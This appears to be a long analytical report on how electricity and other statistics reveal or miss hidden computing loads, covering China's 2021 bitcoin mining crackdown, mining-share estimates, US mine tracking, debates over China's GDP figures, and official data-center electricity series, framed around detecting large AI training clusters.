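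Chinese authorities banned bitcoin mining partly because they had concluded that the mines' electricity use was driving up demand for coal in some areas, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021). On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown, and within a month all four provinces had issued their own orders.

On June 18, Sichuan told its electricity companies to find and disconnect the mines among their customers. State Grid's provincial company had identified 26 suspected mines, which had to close by June 20, according to Forkast's *Chinese crypto mining ban coming to Sichuan*. Large mines on the public grid were evidently easy to find because they were paying customers with an unusual load, and until that spring most had little reason to conceal it. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) noted that Inner Mongolia and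 Qinghai also asked residents to report mines.

Some mines did not buy their power from the grid. Forkast reported from Yunnan that miners commonly bought it directly from hydroelectric stations to avoid grid fees, and Fortune (2021) reported that the province's energy bureau targeted these deals. A grid company has no meter at such a site. It is more likely to catch a mine that steals power from its lines, because it can compare the electricity entering a line with the total on customers' meters. In Tianjin in 2018, the gap between the two rose to 28% on one line, and police found 600 mining computers behind a bypassed meter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tianjin police seize 600 bitcoin mining computers*.

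After the large mines closed, China turned to finding small ones. Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners* describes renewed notices from State Grid telling its provincial companies to remove miners from their networks. According to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021), the utility looked for abnormal consumption by homes and businesses, while state-owned internet providers looked for connections to mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool's servers have known internet addresses, so a provider can see which customers connect to them. Miners responded by disguising their connections, running their machines for only part of the week, or moving them into factories that already used a lot of electricity.

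Forkast reported that the telecommunications regulator in Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, with a combined consumption of 260,000 kWh a day. That is an average of 10.8 MW for the whole province, or 2.4 kW per address, about enough for two mining machines. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune (2021). The regulator found the addresses through their network traffic and probably calculated the electricity figure from the computing power, so the case provides little evidence about whether electricity records can reveal mining.

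Inspectors in neighboring Zhejiang found 34 state-owned bodies mining deliberately and another 32 whose computers were mining because of malware, according to Forkast. The authorities penalized 48 people.

National rules became stricter that autumn. A notice of September 3 banned mining under the name of a data center, and in November the national planning agency told provinces they were responsible for monitoring and clearing out mines in their territory. Both orders appear in *虚拟货币“挖矿”活动防治指南*, a guide for universities in Guangdong by 广东省高等教育学会信息网络专业委员会. The job of reporting illegal mines therefore often fell to the local governments that had welcomed them.

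### The Cambridge estimates

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported that China's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021 and rose back above a fifth in September.

| Period | China's share of bitcoin mining | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | Cambridge |
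| January 2022 | 21.11% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | about 14% | Luxor, a mining services company |

Cambridge locates miners using data from cooperating mining pools, not electricity records. The pools see the internet address of each miner who connects to them and give Cambridge totals for each country. Cambridge assumes that the same shares apply to the whole network, whose total computing power anyone can estimate from the public ledger. It then converts computing power to electricity use by assuming a mix of machines that could operate at a profit. This last step adds a lot of uncertainty. At the end of January 2024, Cambridge estimated that miners worldwide were using 19 GW, with a range of 9.1 to 44 GW.

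The country shares have two other weaknesses. The cooperating pools cover only 32% to 38% of the network, and miners in other pools may be spread differently across countries. A miner can also connect through a server in another country and so appear to be there. Cambridge's figures put 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

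George and colleagues defended the data by arguing that a distant server delays a miner's answers and so costs the miner money. They also compared Cambridge's figure for Chinese computing power before the ban with the fall in the network's total computing power afterward. The two were close. Because a false internet address cannot affect the network's total, this is good evidence that most Chinese miners did switch off.

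Cambridge doubts that mines on this scale could have found new hidden sites within a month. It thinks that many of the miners had kept operating all summer behind foreign addresses, then reappeared in the data when they grew more confident and switched to servers inside China. If so, the summer estimate of zero was too low, and the jump in September was mostly a change in how miners connected.

Cambridge attributed 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second to China in September 2021, a fifth of world mining and a large load to hide. Based on the machine specifications in the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), that computing power would take about 3 GW on the old Antminer S9 or 0.8 GW on the much newer Whatsminer M50S. The real figure was probably in between, so even if Cambridge overestimated China's share by half, mines were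 drawing hundreds of megawatts in defiance of the ban.

More recent figures for China are inconsistent. Cambridge's published country series still ended in January 2022 when EIA used it in early 2024. The Congressional Research Service also describes a 2024 survey of companies with about 48% of the network's computing power, in which the United States accounted for 75.4% of the reported electricity use and China was not among the top five countries. But operators of illegal mines are unlikely to answer an industry survey. Luxor's estimate for late 2025 puts China third, behind the United States and Russia, with 145 exahashes a second, according to Bitcoin News, which would take about 3.8 GW at the M50S's efficiency. Luxor combines pool data with data on machine sales and the use of mining control software, according to Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*, so its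 estimate does not depend only on internet addresses. For China, Luxor's estimate is more believable than the survey, though still rough.

### The ban in China's electricity statistics

Provincial electricity data offer a separate test of how much mining stopped. George and colleagues compared monthly consumption in the four mining provinces with consumption in the rest of China:

effect of the ban = change in the mining provinces − change in the other provinces

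After adjusting for weather, season and each province's existing trend, the researchers found that the ban reduced consumption by 1,170 GWh a month in each mining province, or about 5%. Together, the four provinces used 4,679 GWh a month less, or 6.4 GW on average. The result held when they also accounted for Covid restrictions, local economic activity (measured by lights at night), and official warnings to provinces that had missed their energy targets.

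The size of the fall is plausible. Cambridge estimated that the whole Bitcoin network drew 12.3 GW in 2022. If it drew about that much before the ban, China's 46% share would have been 5.7 GW, and miners of other cryptocurrencies would have added to that. So the loss of a large computing load was visible in official statistics, but the researchers knew when it happened and which provinces to look at, and the load was about 100 times the size of the 60 MW training cluster in the earlier examples.

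Even when the date of a shutdown is known, its effect on electricity use can be hard to measure. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using miners at 2:45 a.m. Eastern time on September 15, 2022. George and colleagues estimate from hourly data that American electricity consumption then fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW. They also write that Ethereum mining had used about as much energy as Paraguay or Ghana, whose electricity use averages around 2 GW. The estimated American drop is several times the load of all Ethereum miners worldwide, so most of it probably had other causes.

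In China, the fall was clear in three of the four mining provinces but absent in Sichuan. George and colleagues suggest that miners there used small dams not connected to the grid, or that the provincial government was slow to enforce the ban.

### Hidden from the grid or protected by officials

The two explanations for Sichuan also apply to the rest of China. If the grid companies could not detect the mines, those that survived should have been small, off the grid or part of larger loads. If local officials knew about the mines but did not report them, some of the survivors should have been large and connected to the grid.

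There is good evidence that small mines were hard to detect. A home with two mining machines uses no more power than one with an electric heater, and a few hundred machines in a steelworks add little to its electricity bill. Meters also could not show what a known data center was using its power for. In April 2021, Beijing's city government had to ask data centers whether they were mining and how much electricity they used, according to FXStreet (2021).

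But small mines are unlikely to account for all of the hidden load. Jiangsu's search found 4,502 internet addresses, which used an average of 2.4 kW each. At that average, it would take more than 300,000 addresses to reach even 0.8 GW, so much of the surviving computing power must have been in larger mines. Mines on the grid had meters and received bills, and mines beside a dam or a coal plant needed its operator's cooperation.

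The best-documented case of official protection is from Fuzhou, Jiangxi province. Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party chief, supported a mining company that ran about 160,000 machines and used about 10% of the city's electricity from 2017 to 2020 (Yang 2023, *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary*). If the machines were Antminer S9s, a common model at the time, together they drew about 220 MW, more than Colossus 1 was getting from the Memphis grid in 2025.

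The local grid company almost certainly noticed a load of that size. Xiao had departments invent statistics and reclassify the mining company's electricity use. He presented the mine as a "big data" and cloud computing business, and the company's controller recalled telling him that Fuzhou needed such an achievement for its digital economy. According to Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*, Xiao also told the company to put on a performance for visiting officials. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for abuse of power and for taking about 125 million yuan (US$17 million) in bribes over 13 years.

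This happened before the 2021 ban, but after the central government had asked local governments in 2018 to help mining companies leave the business. It is a single case, which the Party publicized as a warning to others. It is still useful for AI because a computing load as large as that of a big training cluster was falsely described on a state-owned grid. Local officials who want to meet targets have similar reasons to distort other economic figures. The 34 state-owned bodies in Zhejiang that mined on purpose are further evidence, on a much smaller scale.

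The first explanation therefore fits the small mines, and the second fits the large ones. The Fuzhou mine escaped attention because the people who knew about it profited from it. A national government that wanted to train a model in secret would not need to deceive its own grid company. A foreign government reading Chinese statistics would see the same false categories that misled the central government, but it could not send inspectors.

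### The American count

Many of the machines that left China went to the United States, whose share of world mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% in January 2022, according to Cambridge's data. George and colleagues tracked the move through customs records, which covered the machines in transit, before they drew any power at their new sites. Chinese exports of mining equipment to the United States rose after the ban, and most of the American imports went to states that already had mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

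EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mines in 21 states. EIA knew the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW. It had both the location and the capacity of only 52. Like the Chinese authorities, EIA had trouble tracking small mines and mines that moved.

EIA found these sites through company reports, trade publications, news articles and mining companies' answers to members of Congress, not by analyzing electricity data. According to Truthout, information on large mines' electricity use is often in private contracts with utilities. The list therefore provides good coverage of companies that want investors or have to answer Congress, but it would probably have missed a 100 MW mine whose owner wanted to avoid attention.

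EIA collects monthly reports from nearly every American power plant, including how much electricity each plant uses on site. These reports show that generation at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania rose sharply from 2021, and that a growing share of the output was used on site. Press and company reports had already linked these plants to mining, but the same pattern could in principle reveal an undeclared data center that took its power directly from a plant, without passing through a utility's meter. In New York, such on-site generation supplies about 1.6 of the 7.7 terawatt-hours that 11 mining operators use, according to a draft state report cited by the Congressional Research Service.

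EIA checked its total in two ways. If the mines ran at 80% of their capacity, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year. Applying Cambridge's estimate of the American share, 38%, to its range for worldwide Bitcoin mining gave 25 to 91 terawatt-hours, or 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity consumption. The first figure falls within the second range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak confirmation.

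To get better figures, EIA asked the White House budget office for permission to run a mandatory survey without the usual public comment period. The office approved the emergency request on January 26, 2024, and EIA planned to collect data monthly from February to July. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued, arguing that there was no emergency to justify skipping public comment. On March 1, EIA withdrew the survey as part of negotiations with the industry. By April 2026, it had not tried again to survey miners, according to the Congressional Research Service, though it had begun its separate surveys of data centers.

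The miners stopped the survey on procedural grounds five weeks after its approval. They did not argue in this case that the government could never ask for their electricity use. A legal industry on a market grid could therefore keep its meter readings out of a national survey without hiding anything. In China, the obstacle to measuring miners' electricity use was illegal mines and the officials who protected them.

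### A heat image of Rockdale

Satellites can provide a check that does not depend on companies or utilities. Two of the largest American mines stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and their operators estimate each could need up to 500 MW. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a mine in Rockdale with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu said the heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were running and which were dormant.

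If this is right, thermal images can show whether cooling equipment is running, which ordinary photographs cannot. A series of thermal images could show when a new building began operating, or whether a site said to be idle really was.

But the only source for the claim is SatVu, which sells the images. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeats the company's description and attributes it to SatVu. SatVu gave no estimate of the mine's power and no meter reading for comparison. Rockdale would be a good place to test the method, because the grid operator publishes data after 60 days on large Texas mines that sell reductions in demand. Researchers could compare a series of images with the published load to see how closely the heat follows it. Even if the test succeeded, the images would not distinguish mining from AI training, since both turn nearly all of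 their electricity into heat.

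## Electricity as a check on China's growth figures

George and colleagues took China's provincial electricity figures as given when they measured the effect of the mining ban. Other economists have used the same kind of figures to check whether China's economy grows as fast as its government reports. They use electricity as a proxy indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure or distrusted. The distrusted quantity here is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces. A foreign government looking for AI training in Chinese grid statistics would depend on the same figures, and the long argument over GDP has exposed many of their weaknesses.

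### Falling energy use, 1997 to 2000

Rawski (2001), in *What is happening to China’s GDP statistics?*, argued that China had greatly exaggerated its growth from 1998 onward. Official GDP rose by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000, while reported energy use fell by 12.8%. If both figures were right, China cut the energy it needed per unit of output by

1 − (0.872 ÷ 1.247) ≈ 30%

in three years. Rawski looked at other periods of fast growth in Asia, including an earlier one in China, and found nothing similar.

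| Period | GDP growth | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–61 | 52.8% | +40.1% |
| Taiwan, 1967–71 | 49.7% | +85.2% |
| South Korea, 1977–81 | 21.6% | +33.6% |
| China, 1987–91 | 31.8% | +19.8% |
| China, 1997–2000 | 24.7% | −12.8% |

Other official figures for 1998 looked just as odd. Industrial production rose by 10.75%, although physical output fell for 53 of 94 major products. Investment rose by 13.9%, but steel consumption and cement output each rose by less than 5%.

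Rawski used air travel to estimate an upper limit for growth that year. Airlines had cut domestic fares by 30% to 40%, and their customers' incomes were probably rising faster than average, so air travel should have grown faster than the economy. Domestic passenger-miles rose by only 2.2%, and Rawski concluded that GDP had grown by no more than that, compared with the official 7.8%. One industry is weak evidence for national growth. Rawski put total growth from 1997 to 2001 at between 0.4% and 11.4%, and described his estimates as little more than guesses. An official at the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), which compiles China's GDP, asked him why he thought he could do better.

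The economist Nicholas Lardy replied that between 1997 and 2001 government revenue had risen by 90% and imports by 70%, which would be strange in a stagnant economy. *The Reliability of China's Growth Figures* (Movshuk, 2002) found that both numbers are weaker evidence of growth than they appear. In 1998 the authorities began a campaign against smuggling, so goods that had entered China unrecorded started to appear in customs data. Exporting countries' records show that their exports to China rose by only about 36%. A campaign against tax evasion in the same period probably raised revenue without a matching rise in output. Even so, a 36% rise in imports is hard to reconcile with Rawski's lowest estimate of almost no growth in four years.

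Movshuk also identified a cause of overstated growth that requires no dishonesty. To calculate real growth, statisticians remove the effect of rising prices. The NBS left much of this work to the companies, which reported their output both at current prices and at the prices of a base year. Many small companies reported the same number twice. If a factory's sales rise by 10% while its prices rise by 6.5%, its real output grows by about 3.3%, but a factory that ignores the price change reports 10%. In the 1990s, the bureau's own survey of producer prices typically showed inflation of 6.5% a year, while the price index behind industrial GDP showed 4.8%. The difference would have overstated industrial growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year. Comparing GDP with energy use might reveal such an error but could not distinguish it from fraud.

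Some of Rawski's discrepancy came from errors in the energy data. Coal accounted for the reported fall, while consumption of electricity, oil and gas kept rising. The government was closing small coal mines at the time, and Wallace notes in *Juking the Stats?* (2014) that this policy led to under-reporting of coal use. Some mines presumably kept operating without reporting their output. In an official series from about 2004, the National Bureau of Statistics of China put the fall in energy use from 1997 to 2000 at 5.4%, less than half Rawski's figure. Most of the correction was for 1999, when the fall was revised from 7.8% to 1.6%. With the newer figures, energy use per unit of output fell by 24% instead of 30%. That is still a very fast fall, so the correction weakens Rawski's case but does not refute it.

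### The Li Keqiang index

In March 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the US ambassador, Clark Randt, that GDP figures were "man-made" and unreliable. Li was then the Communist Party secretary of Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast. Wallace quotes the embassy's cable about the conversation, which WikiLeaks later published. Li judged Liaoning's economy by electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans, and said with a smile that other statistics were "for reference only". He considered the freight and loan figures fairly accurate because railways charge by weight and banks charge interest. Electricity figures have the same advantage because customers pay for each unit.

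Analysts turned the remark into an index for the whole country, which *The Economist* has published:

index growth = (electricity growth + rail freight growth + bank loan growth) ÷ 3

The analysts added the equal weights; the passage in the cable does not mention any. Bloomberg has also used a version that gives electricity and loans 40% each and freight 20%.

The choice of weights can matter more than the data. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) used satellite images, in a method described below, to estimate weights of 33% for electricity, 8% for freight and 59% for loans. Suppose that in one year electricity use grows by 1%, freight falls by 10% and loans grow by 13%.

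| Weights for electricity, freight and loans | Index growth |
|---|---|
| One third each | 1.3% |
| 40%, 20%, 40% (Bloomberg) | 3.6% |
| 33%, 8%, 59% (Clark and colleagues) | 7.2% |

The same data suggest a near-recession with the first set of weights and a boom by most countries' standards with the last.

China's stock market crashed in June 2015, and in August the government unexpectedly devalued the currency. The Li Keqiang index fell sharply, mainly because rail freight declined, yet official growth slowed only from 7.2% in 2014 to 6.8% at the end of 2015. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, many private indices put the true rate below 5%, and some below 3%.

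### Night lights and bank loans

Clark and colleagues wanted to choose the weights using evidence that Chinese statisticians had not produced, so they used China's brightness at night. An American weather satellite program records this for each square kilometer on a scale from 0 to 63. Brightness tends to rise with economic activity. Clouds and aging satellites make the measure noisy, but these errors should be unrelated to whether a provincial official exaggerates output.

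The researchers divided China into 27 areas and compared changes in brightness from 2004 to 2013 with changes in electricity production, rail freight and loans. They removed nationwide changes in each year, such as the jump in recorded brightness when a more sensitive satellite went into service in 2010. This left differences between provinces. When one indicator grew by an extra 1% and the other two did not, brightness grew by an extra 0.153% for electricity, 0.035% for freight and 0.275% for loans. If the errors in the lights are unrelated to those in the other data, the best weight for each indicator is its share of the total. For electricity:

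0.153 ÷ (0.153 + 0.035 + 0.275) ≈ 33%

To convert the new index into GDP growth, Clark and colleagues matched it to official growth between 2005 and 2012 and projected it forward. They estimated growth of 8.2% for the last quarter of 2015, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 9.2%, compared with an official rate of 6.6% on the logarithmic scale they used. Adding official provincial GDP as a fourth indicator lowered their estimate to 7.2%.

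Electricity use complicates this test because lighting contributes to it. A city that installs more streetlights looks brighter and uses more power, whether or not it produces more. Clark and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that some or all of the link between electricity and brightness was spurious. This reduced the weight on electricity, increased the weight on loans, and raised the estimate of Chinese growth further.

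Their result therefore depends heavily on bank loans, which kept growing at 12% to 13% a year while freight collapsed. It also depends on the official GDP figures for 2005 to 2012, which the researchers used to set the scale. If China had overstated its growth by two percentage points in each of those years, the index would overstate growth by the same amount. The test is better evidence against a sudden collapse in 2015 than for the claim that China understates its growth.

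### Foreign customs records

Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, used trade as their independent check. Imports usually rise when an economy is doing well, and in the United States their correlation with GDP is about 0.8. For each quarter from 2000 to 2014, they added up the goods exports to China and Hong Kong recorded by the United States, the euro area and Japan, whose records Chinese officials did not control.

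They then tested all 1,023 possible combinations of ten Chinese indicators other than GDP. For each combination, they calculated the first principal component, the weighted average that captures as much of the indicators' shared movement as possible, and measured how closely it followed the trade figures. The best combination was electricity, rail freight, the supply of raw materials and retail sales. Lending had no statistically significant relationship with trade.

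GDP followed the trade figures poorly before 2008 and much better afterward. Fernald and colleagues suggest that officials may have wanted more accurate statistics to manage the financial crisis. Even then, GDP added little to the best indicators, and including it worsened predictions for 2013 and 2014.

This is good evidence that China's national electricity figures rise and fall with the real economy. It is much weaker evidence about average growth. Suppose true growth goes from 8% to 5% and back to 8%, and the government reports 10%, 7% and 10%. The reported figures follow the business cycle but are two points too high each time.

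Official figures can also err in the opposite way, by getting average growth right but understating its fluctuations. Fernald and Spiegel (2019), in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, updated the work with an index of eight indicators and found that Chinese statistics had generally become more reliable. But they also found that since 2013, official GDP growth had hardly varied from a slowly declining trend, while imports and the index continued to fluctuate. In a downturn, such smoothing would overstate growth, so it would look the same as exaggeration.

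### Tax receipts and promotions

Local governments collect most of the data behind China's GDP, and their leaders have a better chance of promotion if growth is high. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) knows this and adjusts their figures downward. From the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5% more than the bureau's national figure. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked whether the bureau's correction was large enough.

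The researchers mainly used value-added tax receipts as their check. A local government that exaggerates its receipts has to pass more money to Beijing, which discourages exaggeration. Before 2008, receipts were roughly in line with the GDP published by the National Bureau of Statistics. Afterward they grew more slowly than reported output. The researchers concluded that China had overstated nominal growth, which includes inflation, by about 1.8 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2016.

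They also estimated growth with a statistical model that uses electricity. The researchers fitted it to data from 2000 to 2007 on how each province's industrial output moved with its night lights, tax payments, electricity consumption, rail freight and foreign trade, then used these indicators to predict industrial output in later years. Bank loans failed their test of which indicators to keep, and there was also an economic reason to exclude them. After the government's stimulus of late 2008, local governments borrowed heavily, largely for infrastructure, so a given amount of lending no longer corresponded to the same amount of production.

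The version of the model without lights or tax implied a smaller overstatement than the tax data did. The economist David Dollar made this comparison in a comment published with the paper.

| Years | Overstatement according to tax receipts | Overstatement according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3.3 points a year | −0.4 points a year |
| 2012–16 | 1.3 points a year | 1.0 point a year |

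Electricity, freight and trade data for 2010 and 2011 do not show the slowdown that tax receipts suggest. Dollar notes that China changed its tax exemptions for exporters around then, which could have reduced receipts without any fall in output. He considers the robust finding to be that growth was overstated by about one percentage point a year. That estimate is more convincing than 1.8 points because two quite different methods produce it for 2012 to 2016.

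It also conflicts with Clark and colleagues' conclusion, largely because of bank loans. Their estimate that growth was understated depends on the relationship between loans and growth staying the same after 2008. Chen and colleagues had reasons to doubt this, and Fernald and colleagues found no link between lending and trade. The dispute does little to discredit electricity as an indicator, since Clark and colleagues gave it a positive weight and both other teams included it in their preferred models.

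Some provinces later admitted exaggerating their GDP. After corruption investigations brought down local leaders in Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, the two provinces published new GDP figures about 22% and 11% below those of the previous year. From tax data, Chen and colleagues estimated that Liaoning had overstated its GDP by about 9% and Inner Mongolia by about 15%. Their method identified the right provinces, but its estimates were far from the admitted amounts. The admissions may also be inaccurate. Another commenter, Wei Xiong, notes that new leaders have a reason to exaggerate their predecessors' deceptions, because a poorer province can ask Beijing for more money.

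Wallace looked for the motive more directly. He reasoned that officials would exaggerate most when promotions were at stake, and that they would change GDP, which makes headlines, sooner than electricity, which few people read about. For 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, he calculated

gap = GDP growth − electricity consumption growth

and compared ordinary years with those in which a province got a new governor or Party secretary. The gap was about one percentage point wider in the years with a change of leader. Quarterly data gave a similar or slightly larger difference.

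The finding fits the theory but is not strong proof. The standard error is about half a point, so the annual result is only marginally significant. A new leader who closed steelworks and encouraged services would also widen the gap without falsifying any figures. Wallace allows for this by including industrial growth in his model, but he has to take those figures from the provinces' own reports, and Chen and colleagues found that industry is where provinces exaggerate.

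At the national level, Wallace points to the financial crisis. In early 2009, electricity production was about 10% lower than a year before, while official GDP growth had fallen only to 6.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Heavy industry may explain this suspicious-looking gap, because it suffered badly in the crisis and accounts for a far larger share of electricity use than of GDP.

### When services replace steel

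Imagine an economy with an output of 1,000 billion yuan, half from steel and half from services. The steelworks use 0.16 kWh for each yuan of output and the service companies 0.04 kWh. Steel therefore takes 80 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity and services take 20. Growth in the next year is

output growth = 0.5 × steel growth + 0.5 × services growth

electricity growth = 0.8 × steel growth + 0.2 × services growth

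The table shows four ways in which this economy could grow by 7%.

| Steel | Services | Output | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12% | +2% | +7% | +10% |
| +7% | +7% | +7% | +7% |
| +2% | +12% | +7% | +4% |
| −2% | +16% | +7% | +1.6% |

The government falsifies nothing in this example, but an analyst who expected electricity and output to grow together would accuse it of exaggerating in the last two rows. In the first row, the government could overstate growth by three percentage points without the analyst noticing. Rail freight makes the problem worse because it includes goods such as coal and steel but leaves out services such as haircuts and software.

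China has gone through such a shift, with services growing from about 43% of GDP in 2007 to 52% in 2017, according to Chen and colleagues. This is why their preferred model predicts only industrial output. When they applied the same approach to all of GDP, the result implied that China had overstated its growth in 2015 by more than five percentage points. They regard that figure as unreliable because the model does not account for the rise of services.

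The New York Fed gives the same explanation for the decline in freight and expects the usual Li Keqiang index to become more misleading as services grow. Li's choice of indicators was reasonable for Liaoning in 2007, because heavy industry dominated the province, but it is much less suited to Shanghai.

In the imaginary economy, a change in the mix of industries moves electricity growth several percentage points away from output growth. The overstatement economists are trying to detect is probably about one point. Total electricity use can therefore reveal a large exaggeration, but it cannot show whether China grew by 5% or 6% in a given year. Comparing industrial electricity with industrial output works better because it removes the largest shift, although a move from steel to electronics within industry still causes a smaller version of the same problem.

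### Falsified, revised and differently defined figures

All of these tests assume that officials do not falsify the electricity data, but some may have begun to. In June 2012, during a slowdown, Keith Bradsher reported in *The New York Times* that, according to power industry executives, local officials were pressing plant managers to hide the fall in electricity use. By then, analysts abroad were watching electricity use because they distrusted the GDP figures, which gave officials a reason to alter the electricity figures too.

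Physical quantities can be misreported too. Movshuk describes a study of China's reported fish catch, which rose to 10.1 million tonnes in 1999. A model that worked well in most of the world's seas predicted 5.5 million. Electricity figures are harder to invent than catch figures because the generator that sells the power, the grid company that carries it and the customer that pays for it all have records. But in China, where the grid is state-owned, local officials may have influence over more than one of these parties.

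If provinces falsified power data in 2012, as alleged, the national effect was probably modest. Electricity was among the indicators that best matched foreign trade records between 2008 and 2014, and the match should have been worse if many provinces had been inventing data. A few provinces could still have done so for a few months, which matters more for studies of a single province than for studies of the whole country.

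Officials can also have a reason to underreport energy use. *China Gets Greener?*, an opinion piece from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that the Party's endorsement of energy efficiency in 2005 may have distorted energy data because provinces hurried to show progress. A province that wanted to look both rich and efficient would overstate its GDP and understate its energy use. A reader who trusted the energy figure would then overestimate how much the province had inflated its GDP. Since the 2012 reports described pressure to overstate electricity use, no single correction can fix the figures for every year.

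In 2015, the NBS made the largest known change to China's energy statistics when it raised its estimates of past coal consumption. According to EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), the new figures for 2000 to 2013 were up to 14% higher than the old ones. For 2013 alone, the revision added about 340 million tons of coal equivalent, about a quarter of China's total reported energy use in 1997. According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, the bureau attributed the change to an economic census for 2013 that had counted small and medium-sized companies better.

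The revision showed that the earlier coal figures were badly wrong, but not that anyone had falsified them. A statistical office that wanted to deceive would hardly have published the revision. It also concerned coal rather than electricity, and a census is more likely to find missing coal than missing grid power. A small brickworks can buy coal by the truckload without appearing in any survey, but it needs a metered connection to buy electricity from the grid.

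Electricity that never passes through a utility's meter is the exception. Some factories have their own power stations, and a national total includes their output only if the owner reports it or statisticians estimate it. Suppose an aluminum smelter that generates 1 TWh a year for its own use closes its power station and buys the same amount from the grid. The grid company's sales rise by 1 TWh, although the smelter makes no more aluminum. If the national total had left out the power station's output, it also rises by 1 TWh. Bitcoin mines that bought power directly from dams in Yunnan could have caused the opposite error, because they used electricity that the grid's records missed.

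Differences in definition can be larger than any of these errors. The National Energy Administration (NEA) put China's electricity consumption in 2025 at 10,368 TWh, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) put it at just over 9,500 TWh. The gap of nearly 870 TWh equals a steady draw of 99 GW, more than three times the 30 GW of AI data centers in Epoch AI's comparison of national grids.

The gap is probably there because the agencies count different things. The IEA describes its figure as net demand. Unlike a gross figure, a net figure normally leaves out the electricity that power stations use to run their own pumps and fans, and the electricity that power lines lose as heat. Each typically takes several percent of generation, so together they could account for the gap, which is about 8% of the NEA's total.

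Either figure can be used alone, but combining them gives a false growth rate. The IEA reports growth of 5.1% in 2025, which implies about 9,040 TWh in 2024. Comparing that with the NEA's figure for 2025 would give growth of 15%, which an analyst might mistake for evidence of an enormous hidden load. Confusing production with consumption is a smaller version of the same mistake. Li spoke of electricity consumption, while Clark and colleagues used production. Production and consumption are close for the country as a whole, but they can differ greatly in a province such as Inner Mongolia, which exports power to the coast.

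The pattern of a discrepancy helps to identify its cause. A difference in definition tends to produce a gap of about the same percentage every year. A revision changes many past years at once, and the statistical office announces it, although in 2015 the first sign was a few new numbers in a yearbook. Falsification should be greatest in the places and years where officials gain most from it, the pattern Wallace looked for. An isolated jump in one province fits none of these patterns well, and a new factory or data center would be a more natural explanation.

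### Cars and data centers in 2025

For most of this dispute, skeptics worried that electricity use was growing too slowly to support the official GDP figures. Electric cars and data centers create the opposite problem because they can make electricity use grow faster than GDP. When a driver replaces a gasoline car with an electric one, electricity use rises even if the driver travels no farther. A data center that trains an AI model uses electricity for months before the model earns anything, and some models may never earn anything.

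In the imaginary economy of steel and services, suppose that steel output stays the same and services grow by 8%. Total output rises by 4%, and electricity use rises from 100 to 101.6 TWh. If car charging and new data centers add another 5.4 TWh, electricity use reaches 107 TWh, a rise of 7%. A government that claimed 7% growth would then be overstating it by three points, but its claim would match the rise in electricity use.

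The IEA's figures show that electricity demand in China has been growing faster outside industry than within it.

| Year | Growth in total demand | Growth in industrial demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| 2024 | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 5.1% | 3.7% |

The IEA attributes the strong growth in buildings and transport to rising incomes, more household appliances and the spread of electric vehicles. It links the slowdown in industry to trade barriers, global economic uncertainty and weak consumption in China. Total electricity growth sped up in 2024 while industrial growth was already slowing, so the total alone would not have shown the industrial slowdown.

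Data centers accounted for at most about 15% of the growth in China's electricity demand in 2025. Chinese demand rose by about 460 TWh, while the electricity used by all the world's data centers rose by about 70 TWh. Transport added a little over 80 TWh worldwide, so the two together could have accounted for at most about a third of the Chinese increase, or 1.7 of the 5.1 percentage points. The true share must have been smaller, since both also grew in other countries.

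That is still enough to distort a comparison with GDP, where the dispute is over about one percentage point. The effect on total demand was larger in the United States, where data centers accounted for around half of the 2% growth in electricity use in 2025, so the total had become a poor guide to the rest of the economy. An analyst looking for AI data centers needs to isolate this part of the growth. In China's total, it is mixed with much larger increases from factories, air conditioners and appliances, so separating it requires a narrower category, such as the one behind China's official figures for data-center electricity.

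## China's official figures for data-center electricity

Alongside China's total electricity consumption, the NEA publishes a monthly figure for internet data services. It is the one national series that bears directly on AI. In the first half of 2026 the category used 49.4 TWh, 44% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). Dividing by the 4,344 hours in those six months gives the average load:

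49.4 TWh ÷ 4,344 hours ≈ 11.4 GW

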